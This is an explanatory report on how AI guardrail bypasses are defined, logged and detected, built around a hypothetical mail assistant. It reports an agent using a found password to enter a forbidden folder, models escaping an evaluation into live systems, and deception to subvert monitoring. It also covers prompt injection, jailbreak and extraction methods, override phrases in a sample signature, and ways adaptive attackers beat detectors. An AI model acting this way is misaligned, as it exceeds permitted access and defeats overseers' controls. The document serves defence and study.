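Legal definitions can be narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must have led to harm such as a death or the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Most of the mail assistant's bypasses would not have to be reported under the EU definition, so the number of official reports would give little idea of how often the guardrail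 fails.

### A blocked prompt

A prompt that the guardrail blocks is only an attempted bypass, and some definitions would not call it an attack. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists an older NIST definition that covers only threats that have had an effect, alongside others that include attempts. Counting attempts is more useful, because the same person may try again a minute later with different wording.

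The word "blocked" can mislead when a guardrail acts partway through an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails at the AI company Anthropic that check an answer while the model is still writing it. In one set of tests, the researchers counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge this may understate how often attacks succeed. If half of a dangerous answer reaches the user before the guardrail cuts it off, the attack is a bypass even though the log shows a block, because the attacker may already have what they wanted.

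### A jailbreak with harmless output

A jailbreak can get a model to answer without the answer being useful. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's guardrails, they counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer can fall short of that because disguising a request also makes the task harder for the model. The researchers tried two disguises on a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other.

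This kind of jailbreak is still a bypass. It got the model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked, and an attacker can improve a method that partly works. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to do this because the difference between the two scores suggests that some methods will reduce the model's ability less. Their threshold is reasonable for measuring how much help an attacker gets, but a security team that used it to count bypasses would ignore an attack until it worked well.

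An attack is only an attempt if the model's answer contains nothing the safeguards were meant to withhold. For example, a model that responds to a disguised request for weapons instructions with a harmless story has not been jailbroken.

### A poisoned document that the assistant ignores

Suppose an outsider gets a document with hidden instructions into the company's shared folder. The retriever adds it to the model's input, but the assistant answers the employee's question and doesn't follow the instructions. If the company scans new documents for such instructions, the outsider has bypassed the scan. If it doesn't scan them, this is an uncovered attack.

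Nothing has been stolen or changed, so there is no harm yet, but the document puts the company's data at risk as long as it remains in the index. One good answer is weak evidence of safety because the model's output varies. If the assistant has an independent 1-in-50 chance of following the instructions each time it retrieves the document, there is about a 98% chance that it will follow them at least once in 200 retrievals. The team should remove the document as soon as they find it.

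### Attackers who claimed permission

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. Some attackers said they owned the target, and others said they were working on a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated disguises.

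Models did refuse in some cases. One refused to keep helping a person build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written a basic version. Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after being refused. Talos gives no overall success rate, and its logs come from people who carelessly left them behind, so we can't estimate from this finding how often a false claim works. The finding does show that the problem affects more than one company's models.

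A false claim of permission that the model accepts is a bypass if the provider has trained the model to refuse help with break-ins. This holds even if the provider also wants the model to help authorised testers, because the attacker only claimed to be authorised. The model often has no way to check. Talos also found an apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions listed the permitted and forbidden targets of a real bug-bounty programme, and an attacker could have typed a similar list. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos's Nick Biasini said he found it hard to see how to support legitimate testers while keeping criminals out.

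### An authorised test

An authorized tester who attacks the system in the agreed way breaks no rule, so a successful test is not a bypass. It reveals a vulnerability, which belongs on the company's list of flaws. An analyst who hasn't heard about the test should treat the alert as a real attack until someone confirms that it came from a test. That confirmation should come from outside the conversation with the model, for example from the security team's list of scheduled tests.

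A tester has permission only for particular acts. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to people who could defeat its guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose refusal rate was 5% or lower when they counted the test queries, because some people might have been using the programme for other purposes. A tester who used this access to get help with a real break-in would be breaking the rules like any other attacker.

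### A harmful task split into permitted requests

Talos found that some attackers split harmful work across several sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. One group divided an operation among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found little or no evidence of refusals or guardrail activity in that case.

An attacker may carry out a break-in through a series of requests that are each acceptable. If the provider forbids break-ins and intends its safeguards as a whole to prevent them, the attacker has bypassed those safeguards, even though there was no single request that the guardrail should have blocked. A guardrail that examines one request at a time has arguably worked in this case, but the provider runs such checks to prevent harmful tasks.

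If the provider stated beforehand that its safeguards cover only single requests, the attack counts as uncovered instead of as a bypass. This may seem to reward a provider for promising less, so anyone comparing bypass rates should also ask for the number of uncovered attacks.

### Copying a model through paid queries

A customer can pay for every query, stay within the rate limit and use the answers to train a copy of the model. This is an attack on confidentiality if the provider's terms forbid it, and permitted but unwelcome use otherwise. NIST classes model extraction as a privacy violation, by which it means the loss of confidential information about the model.

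Whether the copying is also a bypass depends on why the provider set the query limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 queries a day. If it exists only to stop one customer from overloading the service, copying within the limit is an uncovered attack. If the provider set it to make copying impractical, a successful copy made within the limit is a bypass, because the limit failed at its purpose. A customer who opens 50 accounts and sends 500,000 queries a day has bypassed the limit in either case, if it applies to customers and not to accounts.

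### A guardrail switched off by mistake

During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks. They conclude that even a perfect classifier is useless if a bug or wrong setting undermines it, and they recommend testing the system end to end. On a strict reading of the four conditions, an attack that arrives while the guardrail is off is not a bypass, because no control was in place.

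That reading would produce misleading figures. Suppose a faulty update switches off the mail assistant's guardrail for six hours on a day when 100 attacks arrive at an even rate. All 25 attacks in those six hours get through. The guardrail stops nine in ten of the other 75, so another seven or eight get through, for a total of about 32. If the team left out the 25, it would report only seven or eight bypasses, fewer than the usual 10, even though about three times as many attacks as usual got through.

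These attacks should count as bypasses, because the company intended the guardrail to be on and believed it was. The team should record the cause separately, since correcting a setting is a different job from improving a classifier. If no attack arrives during the six hours, there has been a malfunction but no bypass. If the company turns the guardrail off deliberately, any attacks in that period are uncovered, because the company no longer intends the guardrail to stop them.

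### An agent with no attacker behind it

An agent can break rules without anyone telling it to. Suppose the mail assistant has no access to the payroll folder. While trying to finish a task, it finds an administrator's password in an old message and uses it to open the folder. CISA's glossary, *Explore Terms*, requires an "intentional threat source" for an active attack, and it is debatable whether the assistant is one.

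The four conditions avoid that argument. The assistant had no permission, the company had an access rule to keep it out, the assistant got past the rule, and the payroll data was exposed, so this is a bypass. The team has to find out what the assistant opened, change the password and check where the data went, much as it would if a person had broken in. If the assistant had been allowed to read the folder and had put a salary in the wrong e-mail by mistake, that would be a malfunction, although it could still be an incident.

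Some laws already take this approach. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 includes a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Talos mentions a real case from 2026, in which AI models escaped an authorised OpenAI evaluation and broke into live systems.

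### Why a guardrail cannot count its own misses

Once a team has settled on a definition, it has to count the cases that fit it. The bypass rate is the number of attacks a control misses divided by the total number it was meant to stop. The mail assistant's guardrail missed 10 attacks and stopped 90, so its bypass rate is 10 / (90 + 10), or 10%.

The guardrail's own log gives only part of that sum. It records 90 blocked requests and 999,910 approved ones, but the 10 missed attacks look like the other approved requests because the guardrail didn't recognise them as attacks. The log would show the same 90 blocks if the guardrail had missed no attacks or 1,000, so from the log alone the bypass rate could be zero or 92%.

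For the same reason, the share of traffic that a guardrail flags is a poor measure of its success. Anthropic's newer guardrail flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a December 2025 trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The lower figure could result from fewer false alarms, which would help customers with harmless requests, from more missed attacks, or from both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured resistance to attack separately, with paid testers.

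The testers sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system without finding a jailbreak that made it answer all eight target questions in enough detail. Experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks, which work consistently on most questions in a field, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Tests measure how well a guardrail stops testers, but to estimate how many real attacks get through, a company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the guardrail's decision. One source is later review, in which people or slower software re-examine stored requests with more time and context. Biasini advises organisations to keep prompts and responses so that they can check later what happened. Reviewing a random sample is not enough when attacks are very rare. If one approved request in 100,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 has only about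 a 10% chance of containing at least one, and the team would need to review about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

Effects in other systems, such as a file sent to a stranger, can narrow the search for missed attacks. A second classifier that reads the same text as the first provides less independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers reading the conversation scored attacks more similarly than one such classifier and a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity.

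Other evidence comes from people outside the security team. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services. The figure includes incidents other than attacks, so it isn't a bypass rate, but it shows how much automated monitoring can miss. The Talos logs are also outside evidence because they record requests that models accepted and the models' providers may never have recognised as attacks.

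With two independent sources, a team can estimate the total number of bypasses, including those neither source found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose that in one month the mail-server monitor finds 60 attacks that got past the mail assistant's guardrail, and outside reports reveal 25, five of which the monitor also found. The monitor therefore found one in five of the reported attacks. If it also found one in five of all bypasses, the total is 60 × 5, or 300.

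The accuracy of the estimate depends on how independent the sources are. If both mainly find clumsy attacks, their findings will overlap more. With 15 attacks in common instead of five, the same calculation gives 60 × 25 / 15, or 100, and the team would overlook two thirds of the bypasses.

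## What security teams record from a running AI system, and who can see it

Estimates like these depend on the system logging which message and file were involved in an event and when it happened. The team needs those details to tell whether the mail-server monitor and an outside report found the same attack.

The company already keeps web, network and endpoint logs, as most companies do. Suppose an outsider's e-mail gets the mail assistant to send them a contract. The ordinary logs might contain the following:

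- In the web log, an employee's browser sent the assistant a request at 09:14 and received a normal reply.
- In the network log, the company's server opened an encrypted connection to the model's provider, sent 180 kilobytes and received three.
- In the endpoint log, the employee's laptop was running a browser and started no unusual program.
- In the mail server's log, the assistant's account sent one message with an attachment to an outside address.

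These entries would look the same if the employee had asked the assistant to send the contract. The outsider's instructions appear in the text the model received, but none of these logs contains that text.

Engineers seldom needed to log such content before. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that investigating a slow database query rarely requires reading the stored data, while investigating a bad answer from a language model usually requires reading the prompt and the answer. Ordinary logs are still useful. For example, an attacker who controls only the assistant cannot change the mail server's own record that a file left the company.

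### A request in eight stages

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a typical application into eight stages and suggests what to record at each. "Client" is the paper's term for the software that coordinates the stages. In the mail assistant, the client is the program that passes data between the employee, the model and the tools. Most of the records below come from the paper, and the rest are ordinary logging practice.

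1. The employee submits a prompt. The log should contain the text as typed, the employee's identity, the time, and a task number that every later entry repeats.
2. The client asks which tools are available, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The log should contain the tools' names and descriptions, because an attacker can hide instructions in a description.
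3. The client combines the prompt with the system prompt and the tool list and sends everything to the model. The log should contain the versions of the model and system prompt, and the model's settings. The system may also search documents or use its memory at this point, which Zhang and colleagues label stage 3*. For each document, the log needs an identifier, the source, the date of the last change, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. For each change to memory, it needs the name of the entry, a hash of the new value, and the author.
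4. The model replies with a plan or a tool call. The log should contain the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the model supplies, such as a recipient and an attachment.
5. The client runs the tool and collects the result. The log should contain the arguments it actually used, the result, the outcome of any permission check, and whether a person approved the action. Calls that an access rule refused belong here too.
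6. The client adds the results to a final prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where it puts outside text, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end of a prompt.
7. The model writes its final response, which the log should contain in unedited form.
8. The client delivers the response. The log should also contain the delivered version, so that an analyst can see what a guardrail removed and how much reached the user before it acted.

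An agent may repeat stages 3 to 5 many times in one task, so each step needs its own number. Guardrails can act at several stages, and each guardrail should log its score as well as its verdict. If a guardrail blocks messages that score 0.80 or more, messages that score 0.79 and 0.02 are both approved, but the first is worth reviewing.

Some important changes to an AI system happen outside any request. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a time-stamped record of model updates, changes to safeguards and tool access, and the approvals for each deployment. When a faulty update switched off the assistant's guardrail for six hours, such a record would have given the team the exact period to search for missed attacks.

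Even a complete log shows only what the model received and did, so an analyst has to infer why. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a team can log this text if the provider supplies it. But the reasoning is also model output, and it may leave out whatever led to the action.

Zhang and colleagues argue a position and report no field trial, and they give no figures for how many attacks these records would reveal in a working product or how many false alarms would result. Their example of a mail tool shows why a trial would help. An agent searches a mailbox and gets back a message claiming that the search failed and asking it to delete a project folder to clear the cache. They suggest checking whether a tool's output reads as data or as instructions, and they consider instructions a strong sign of attack because tools should return structured data. This check may work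 for a tool that returns share prices, but it would work badly for the mail assistant because ordinary e-mail is full of requests.

### Which records reveal which attacks

The paper covers 14 categories of threat but leaves out attacks during training and weaknesses unrelated to the language model. The table below includes five kinds of attack from the paper, plus stolen keys.

| Attack | Records that could reveal it | Who usually has them |
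|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | The source and text of retrieved material, and the tool calls that follow in the same task | Deployer |
| Jailbreak | The whole conversation, the guardrail's score for each turn, and similar requests that the model refused | Provider and deployer |
| Poisoned document | Changes to the document index, with their sources, and the documents used for each answer | Deployer |
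| Poisoned memory | Changes to memory, with their authors, and the entries used for each answer | Deployer |
| Model extraction | The number of queries from each account and how similar they are | Provider |
| Stolen key | The key, network address, time and volume of each group of requests | Provider |

Analysts can detect several of these attacks only by comparing many requests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an attacker copies a legal-advice model by sending it about 50,000 carefully written cases, any one of which could come from a lawyer. In another, a planted document keeps appearing in the search results of unrelated users. An analyst can notice the pattern only if the system logs document identifiers for ordinary requests too.

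A team that kept only the requests that the guardrail flagged would save space, but it would have records of the 90 attacks a day that the guardrail stopped and none of the 10 that it missed.

### An outside e-mail and a stolen contract

Here is how the theft of the contract might appear in a good log of the mail assistant:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Task 881; employee Meyer asks for a summary of the morning's mail |
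| 09:14:04 | Mail retrieved | Task 881, step 1; 14 messages, including message 3307 from an outside sender; guardrail approves 3307 with a score of 0.31 |
| 09:14:09 | File opened | Task 881, step 2; file 209, a supplier contract |
| 09:14:12 | Mail sent | Task 881, step 3; file 209 attached; recipient is an outside address |
| 09:14:13 | Mail server accepts message | Assistant's account; same recipient and attachment; labelled task 881, step 3 |
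| 09:14:15 | Response | Task 881; summary of 14 messages that doesn't mention the contract |

Whichever rule raises the alert, it will probably start from the message sent at 09:14:12. The analyst then has to use the task number to trace that message back to message 3307. At a million requests a day, arriving evenly, about 93 other requests begin in the eight seconds between retrieving the mail and sending the file. From the times alone, the analyst could not tell which task sent the contract.

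The employee's identity and request matter because they rule out the most likely innocent explanation. Meyer asked for a summary, which doesn't require sending a contract to anyone. To establish that the recipient is new, the analyst also needs a history of the addresses the company has corresponded with, which the assistant's log doesn't contain.

The entries so far show that the assistant read outside mail and then sent a file, but not that the mail caused it to send the file. Meyer's request brought in 14 messages, so the analyst needs their text. If message 3307 contains a request for the latest contract and the same address that appears in the tool call, that is strong evidence of a link. If the log contains only a hash of the message, the analyst has to find the original in the mailbox and check that its hash matches. An attacker who also got the assistant to delete the message would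 have removed that evidence.

The task number is not enough to trace a delayed attack. Suppose that on Monday message 3307 gets the assistant to save a note about where to send contracts, and on Thursday the assistant acts on the note while working for someone else. The two events have different task numbers and different employees. To connect them, the analyst needs an identifier for the note, a record that it came from message 3307, and a record that Thursday's task used it. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling each response with the memory entries it drew on, which would provide the record of Thursday's use.

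### What each party can see

The company can assemble this log because it runs the client, the mail server and the document index. The provider sees the text that the client sends to the model, including message 3307, and the tool call that the model writes in reply. It may also have its own guardrail scores and measurements of the model's internal activity. But it usually doesn't know that Meyer made the request, whether the client carried out the tool call, or that the company had never written to the recipient before.

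The provider has the advantage of seeing many customers. If 200 companies receive the same malicious e-mail one morning, each may see a single odd message, while the provider could notice the same passage in 200 accounts. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because cloud companies, developers and the businesses that use their models each hold only some of the evidence.

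The company running the mail assistant may not see when someone uses a stolen key, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider and they never reach the assistant's log. The company can still compare its log with the provider's usage report. If the log shows 3,000,000 calls to the model in a day and the report shows 3,040,000, then 40,000 calls made with the company's key are missing from the log. Repeated attempts after network errors could explain a small difference, but the company should check a large one.

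Deployers also depend on the provider for some basic facts, such as which version of a model answered a request. A company may request a model by a general name, and the assistant's behaviour can change when the provider replaces the version behind that name. A customer who only exchanges text with the model cannot see some of the signals that Zhang and colleagues want to monitor, such as changes in the model's internal representation of a conversation. They consider rigorous logging infeasible with text access alone and ask cloud providers to give customers controlled access to more information.

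An organisation that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers can in principle see everything, from the employee's request to the model's internal activity. It can also compare the weights' hash with the published one to check that nobody has altered them. But it has to build all the logging itself, and no provider is watching for misuse across other customers. The developer that released the weights sees none of the traffic. If attackers run such a model themselves, they hold the only records, and investigators will see these only if the attackers leave them behind, as those studied by Talos did.

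Published policies give some idea of what providers monitor. Sidhu and colleagues compared those of 11 AI developers. Seven explicitly described monitoring users. Six explicitly described monitoring outputs, and the other five made only vague or general commitments on outputs. The researchers caution that public documents don't show everything a company does internally. The comparison also doesn't show how many deployers keep logs like the mail assistant's, although deployers have most of the evidence about injections and poisoned documents.

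### A common format for the records

An investigation is easier if the client, the model's provider and the tools use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, is developing such names for generative AI. It records each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, as a "span" with a start and an end. All the spans from one request share an identifier, which could serve as the mail assistant's task number.

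OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the conversation, the agent and its version, the data source, and the response. It has separate fields for the model the client requested and the model that produced the response, which would help a deployer notice a change of version. The data source field might show that text came from the mailbox but not which message it came from, so the company would still have to make its own record of message 3307.

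The most important default is that the system prompt and the messages sent to the model are "opt-in": the software records them only if someone turns this on. This protects privacy, but after an attack, a deployer that accepted the default may have the model's name, the time and the amount of text, but not the text itself. Deployers should therefore decide what content to keep before an attack happens.

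The format is also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that successive versions added details of tool calls, then MCP, then document retrieval, and that in May 2026 a stable version had no public release date. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang recommends adopting the format while keeping track of versions. If an update renames a field, a detection rule that searches for the old name will find nothing, and the security team may mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of attacks.

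### Privacy, retention and secrets

A full log of the mail assistant duplicates much of the staff's correspondence, including messages from customers, job applicants and others who never agreed to the company's monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations collect only what they need to detect and document incidents, and that they replace names with codes or combine records where possible. They acknowledge that this conflicts with tracing an incident in detail, because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. Codes also give limited protection, because the text of an e-mail often reveals who wrote it, and researchers have recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

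One compromise is to keep the text for less time than the other fields. Suppose the full text of a request takes up 50 kilobytes and the other fields take up two. At a million requests a day, 30 days of text takes up 1.5 terabytes, while a year of the other fields takes up 730 gigabytes. The company could delete the text after a month and still see for the rest of the year that task 881 read message 3307 and sent file 209.

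A company that deletes its logs early may have no record of an attack that is discovered late. EchoLeak, for example, became public on 11 June 2025. A customer that kept its logs for 30 days could have searched back only to 12 May, although the flaw had been open in the months before that. Keeping logs longer would have helped, but it would also have meant holding more private correspondence for longer. Once a company suspects an attack, it has to stop routine deletion of the relevant records.

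Logs can leak secrets as well as private messages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books a flight correctly while its logging software saves the customer's card number and security code in readable form. The mail assistant's log could contain passwords from old messages or the token the assistant uses to log in to the mail server. An attacker who gained access to the log could then use the token without tricking the assistant.

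The usual remedy is to remove secrets before writing the entry, and Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking what share of sensitive fields the software masks. But removal can destroy evidence. If the software replaces every password with the same row of asterisks, an analyst can't tell whether the assistant later sent the password in a retrieved message to an outsider. The software could instead replace each secret with its own code, computed with a key stored elsewhere, so that the same password always gets the same code. An ordinary hash would be less safe for something short like a phone number, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

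People who can read the logs also need supervision. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that an insider with privileged access might abuse logs, and they recommend dividing sensitive duties between people. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for staff who repeatedly open the records of particular users. An analyst investigating the contract needs access to task 881, but not to Meyer's other conversations.

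### Making changes to the log visible

Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes are detectable. One way is to include a hash of the previous entry in each entry. If an attacker changes the recipient in the entry for 09:14:12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the attacker can't reach. The assistant should have no permission to edit or delete entries.

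This method reveals changes to existing log entries. It does not detect information that was false when it was written, or events that were never logged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an insider could deliberately disable logging to make a later attack possible. Numbering the entries helps reveal missing ones, and Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the events the client sent with those that arrived in the monitoring system. If the client sent 1,000 events in an hour and 940 arrived, the team should find out what happened to the other 60, even though the cause may be a network fault.

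If an attacker takes over the client, both of these counts may be false. The mail server's separate record is then especially useful, because each message the server sent from the assistant's account should match a tool call in the assistant's log. If a message has no matching call, someone may have removed the log entry or used the account without going through the assistant.

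## How malicious activity is detected

A program can find an email sent without a matching tool call by comparing the mail server's records with the log of tool calls. Most attacks leave no such contradiction. In the log of the stolen contract, all the entries agree, and the hard part is recognising that together they describe a theft. Detection software can compare a request with known attacks, ordinary traffic, other steps of the same task, or what other accounts are doing. Each comparison catches some attacks and misses others, so security teams usually combine several.

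### Text signatures

A signature describes text from a known attack precisely enough for a program to search for it. Analysts often write signatures as rules for YARA, a free tool that malware researchers use to recognise malicious files. Each rule lists strings and the combination in which they must appear. A rule for the mail assistant might list "ignore previous rules", "you are now in debug mode" and some text that imitates the end of a document, then flag any message that contains two of the three.

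Signatures are fast, and an analyst can see exactly why one matched. They work best against copies of a known attack. If the author of message 3307 sent the same text to 40 employees, a signature made from one copy would find the other 39. But an attacker who rewrites or translates the text will usually escape detection, and a security newsletter that quotes the listed phrases will cause a false alarm.

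Even an unchanged phrase can evade an exact-match search if the attacker disguises its characters, for example by inserting invisible ones that a human reader won't notice. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for the disguise itself. Software can convert the text to a standard form and measure how much changed, count the invisible characters, or check whether the text breaks into unusually many tokens for its length. These are only hints, because emoji and Persian text can legitimately contain invisible characters.

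### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can recognise an attack that shares no exact phrase with earlier ones. Its developer supplies examples labelled as attacks or harmless, and the classifier learns which features separate them. It then scores each new text and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold the team has chosen.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on about 1,500 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary ones. The best, a version of the small language model BERT, caught an average of 98.3% of the jailbreaks in the test data over 30 runs. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies caught 84.8%. BERT's overall accuracy of 98.4% implies that it flagged roughly 1.5% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms a day on the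 mail assistant's traffic.

BERT also caught most jailbreaks of kinds it had not seen in training. In each of five tests, the classifier was trained without one family of jailbreaks and then tested on that family. It caught between 92% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the family. The lowest figure was for prompts that give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, which were the least like the others.

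These results probably overstate performance on new attacks. Another classifier, with an accuracy of just over 80%, had assigned most of the prompts to families, so some members of the "missing" family may have stayed in the training data. The prompts were all in English and came from existing collections. The test did not include attackers who knew about the classifier and wrote their prompts to evade it.

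Any classifier that reads only text can also miss injected instructions, because a real supplier and a thief might both write "please send me the latest contract". The guardrail gave message 3307 a score of only 0.31, which may have been reasonable for the words alone. The message was dangerous because an outsider wrote it and the assistant obeyed it.

### Anomaly scores

Anomaly detection, which Denning proposed in 1987, needs no examples of attacks. One method is to score each new request by its distance from ordinary ones.

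For a simple version, describe each of the mail assistant's tasks by two numbers, the files it opens and the messages it sends. Suppose the stored history contains five ordinary tasks:

- (0, 0): summarise the morning's mail
- (1, 0): answer a question from a file
- (1, 1): send a colleague a quotation
- (2, 0): compare two offers
- (2, 1): send a customer two documents

The score for a new task is its average straight-line distance to the three nearest tasks in the history. None of the five ordinary tasks scores above 1.5 against the other four, so the team sets the alert threshold at 3.

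| New task | Files, messages | Three nearest distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction makes the assistant send out a whole folder | (40, 1) | 38.0, 38.0, 39.0 | 38.3 |
| An employee sends 12 invoices to 12 customers | (12, 12) | 14.9, 15.6, 15.6 | 15.3 |
| Task 881, the stolen contract | (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.7 |

The method catches the stolen folder, but it also flags the harmless invoices and misses the contract. Task 881 is identical to sending a colleague a quotation on these two measures.

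The team could add a third number for recipients new to the company and give it five times the weight of the others. Task 881 would then score 5.1 and raise an alert. So would the first reply to a new customer if it had a price list attached. The change also depends on somebody knowing that new addresses matter, although anomaly detection is supposed to work without knowledge of the attack.

Real systems usually compare much longer lists of numbers, such as those a retriever computes from text. Their main weakness, as in the invoice example, is that something can be unusual without being malicious. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) demonstrates this with JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless inputs. In its original test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When the researchers added harmless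 questions of an unfamiliar kind, including some about medical images, that share fell to 57%. JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks, so the drop came mainly from additional false alarms.

To solve this, the researchers also measured the distance to known attacks, and treated a request as suspicious when it was closer to those than to the harmless examples. In a harder test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, JailDAM caught 70.6% of attacks and flagged 27.1% of harmless inputs, while one version of the new method caught 94.1% and flagged 10.1%. However, the method uses the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually can't see. It also loses some of the independence from known attacks that made anomaly detection attractive. It failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of them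 to its training data.

### Rules over sequences of actions

The rule for outsiders' mail raises an alert when, in one task, the assistant reads text from outside and then sends a file to an address that is new to the company. A program applies the rule by grouping the log entries by task number, sorting them by step, and tracking which conditions each task has met. Task 881 meets the first condition at 09:14:04, when the assistant retrieves message 3307. Five seconds later the assistant opens file 209, which is not suspicious by itself. At 09:14:12 it sends the file to an outside address. A check against the company's correspondence shows that the address is new, so the rule raises an alert.

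The mail server accepts the message only a second later, so the alert will probably come too late to stop it. The client could wait for the rule's result before sending anything, but every false alarm would then delay somebody's mail.

The team could reduce false alarms by checking whether the action fits the employee's request. Sending a contract doesn't fit Meyer's request for a summary, but sending a price list would fit a request to answer a new customer. However, a program has to interpret the request to make this comparison, and it may do so incorrectly.

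The rule misses a theft if the attacker has taken over a supplier's mailbox and has the contract sent there, because the company already knows the address. It also misses the delayed attack, in which the assistant saves a note on Monday and acts on it on Thursday. The system could catch the delayed attack by labelling every note from a task that involved outside text and treating later use of the note as reading outside text. But an assistant that reads outside mail all day will soon have labelled most of its memory, and the first condition will then exclude very little.

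Other rules count actions or follow a trend. Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the number of tool calls that each request causes, since a sudden increase may mean that an attacker is trying to run up costs. For jailbreaks, they suggest scoring the safety of each turn and tracking how the scores change. If a higher score means a safer turn and the guardrail acts below 0.50, a conversation that scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 would never trigger the guardrail, but the steady fall is a reason to review the conversation. The fall doesn't prove an attack, since an author developing a crime novel with the model might produce the same pattern.

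Many teams base such rules on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Anthropic found that the catalogue had no entry for a kind of coordination by AI agents that it observed in attacks, and it is discussing possible additions with MITRE. Until MITRE adds an entry, a team could write rules for every listed technique and still have none for this behaviour.

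### Comparing an account's requests with each other

Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. Researchers first studied this problem with image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. If the attacker can't see the model's weights, finding the right alteration may take thousands of queries with nearly identical pictures. Copying a model also takes many queries, but these can differ more from each other.

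PRADA, an early detector for model extraction, examined the distances between a customer's queries and raised an alarm when their distribution looked unlike ordinary use. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) applied a similar idea to altered images. Its detector keeps a history for each account and computes the average distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in that history. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags large distances, it raises an alarm when this distance is too small, because honest customers rarely send the same image repeatedly with tiny changes.

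The researchers converted each picture into a shorter list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar-looking pictures similar lists, so that rotating a picture slightly would not hide the repetition. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary pictures. The provider closes an account when the detector flags it, and the researchers measured success by how many accounts an attacker would need. This measure makes sense if opening an account requires something in limited supply, such as a valid credit card or phone number.

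An attacker can open more accounts if they are easy to get, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector designed for attackers with many accounts. The detector reduces each picture to a small set of hashes that stays almost the same after minor changes, and looks for matches among earlier queries. In the paper's tests, it detected most attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. Rejecting every query it flagged reduced the attackers' success rate to zero.

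But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later showed that attackers who adapted to such detectors could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four of them, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes more broadly that tests of such defences are reliable only if the attacker adapts properly. The same paper notes that PRADA and the detector of Chen and colleagues assume that a defender can tell which queries come from the same person and that attackers rarely work together.

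### Summarising what an account is doing

Language models make the problem harder, because someone who splits a break-in into 30 requests may never send two that look alike, even though they all serve the same purpose. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such a purpose when customers let its model Claude operate a computer. It gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which may come from a developer testing the site or from a fraudster running a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. A classifier that examines one click at a time can't tell the two apart.

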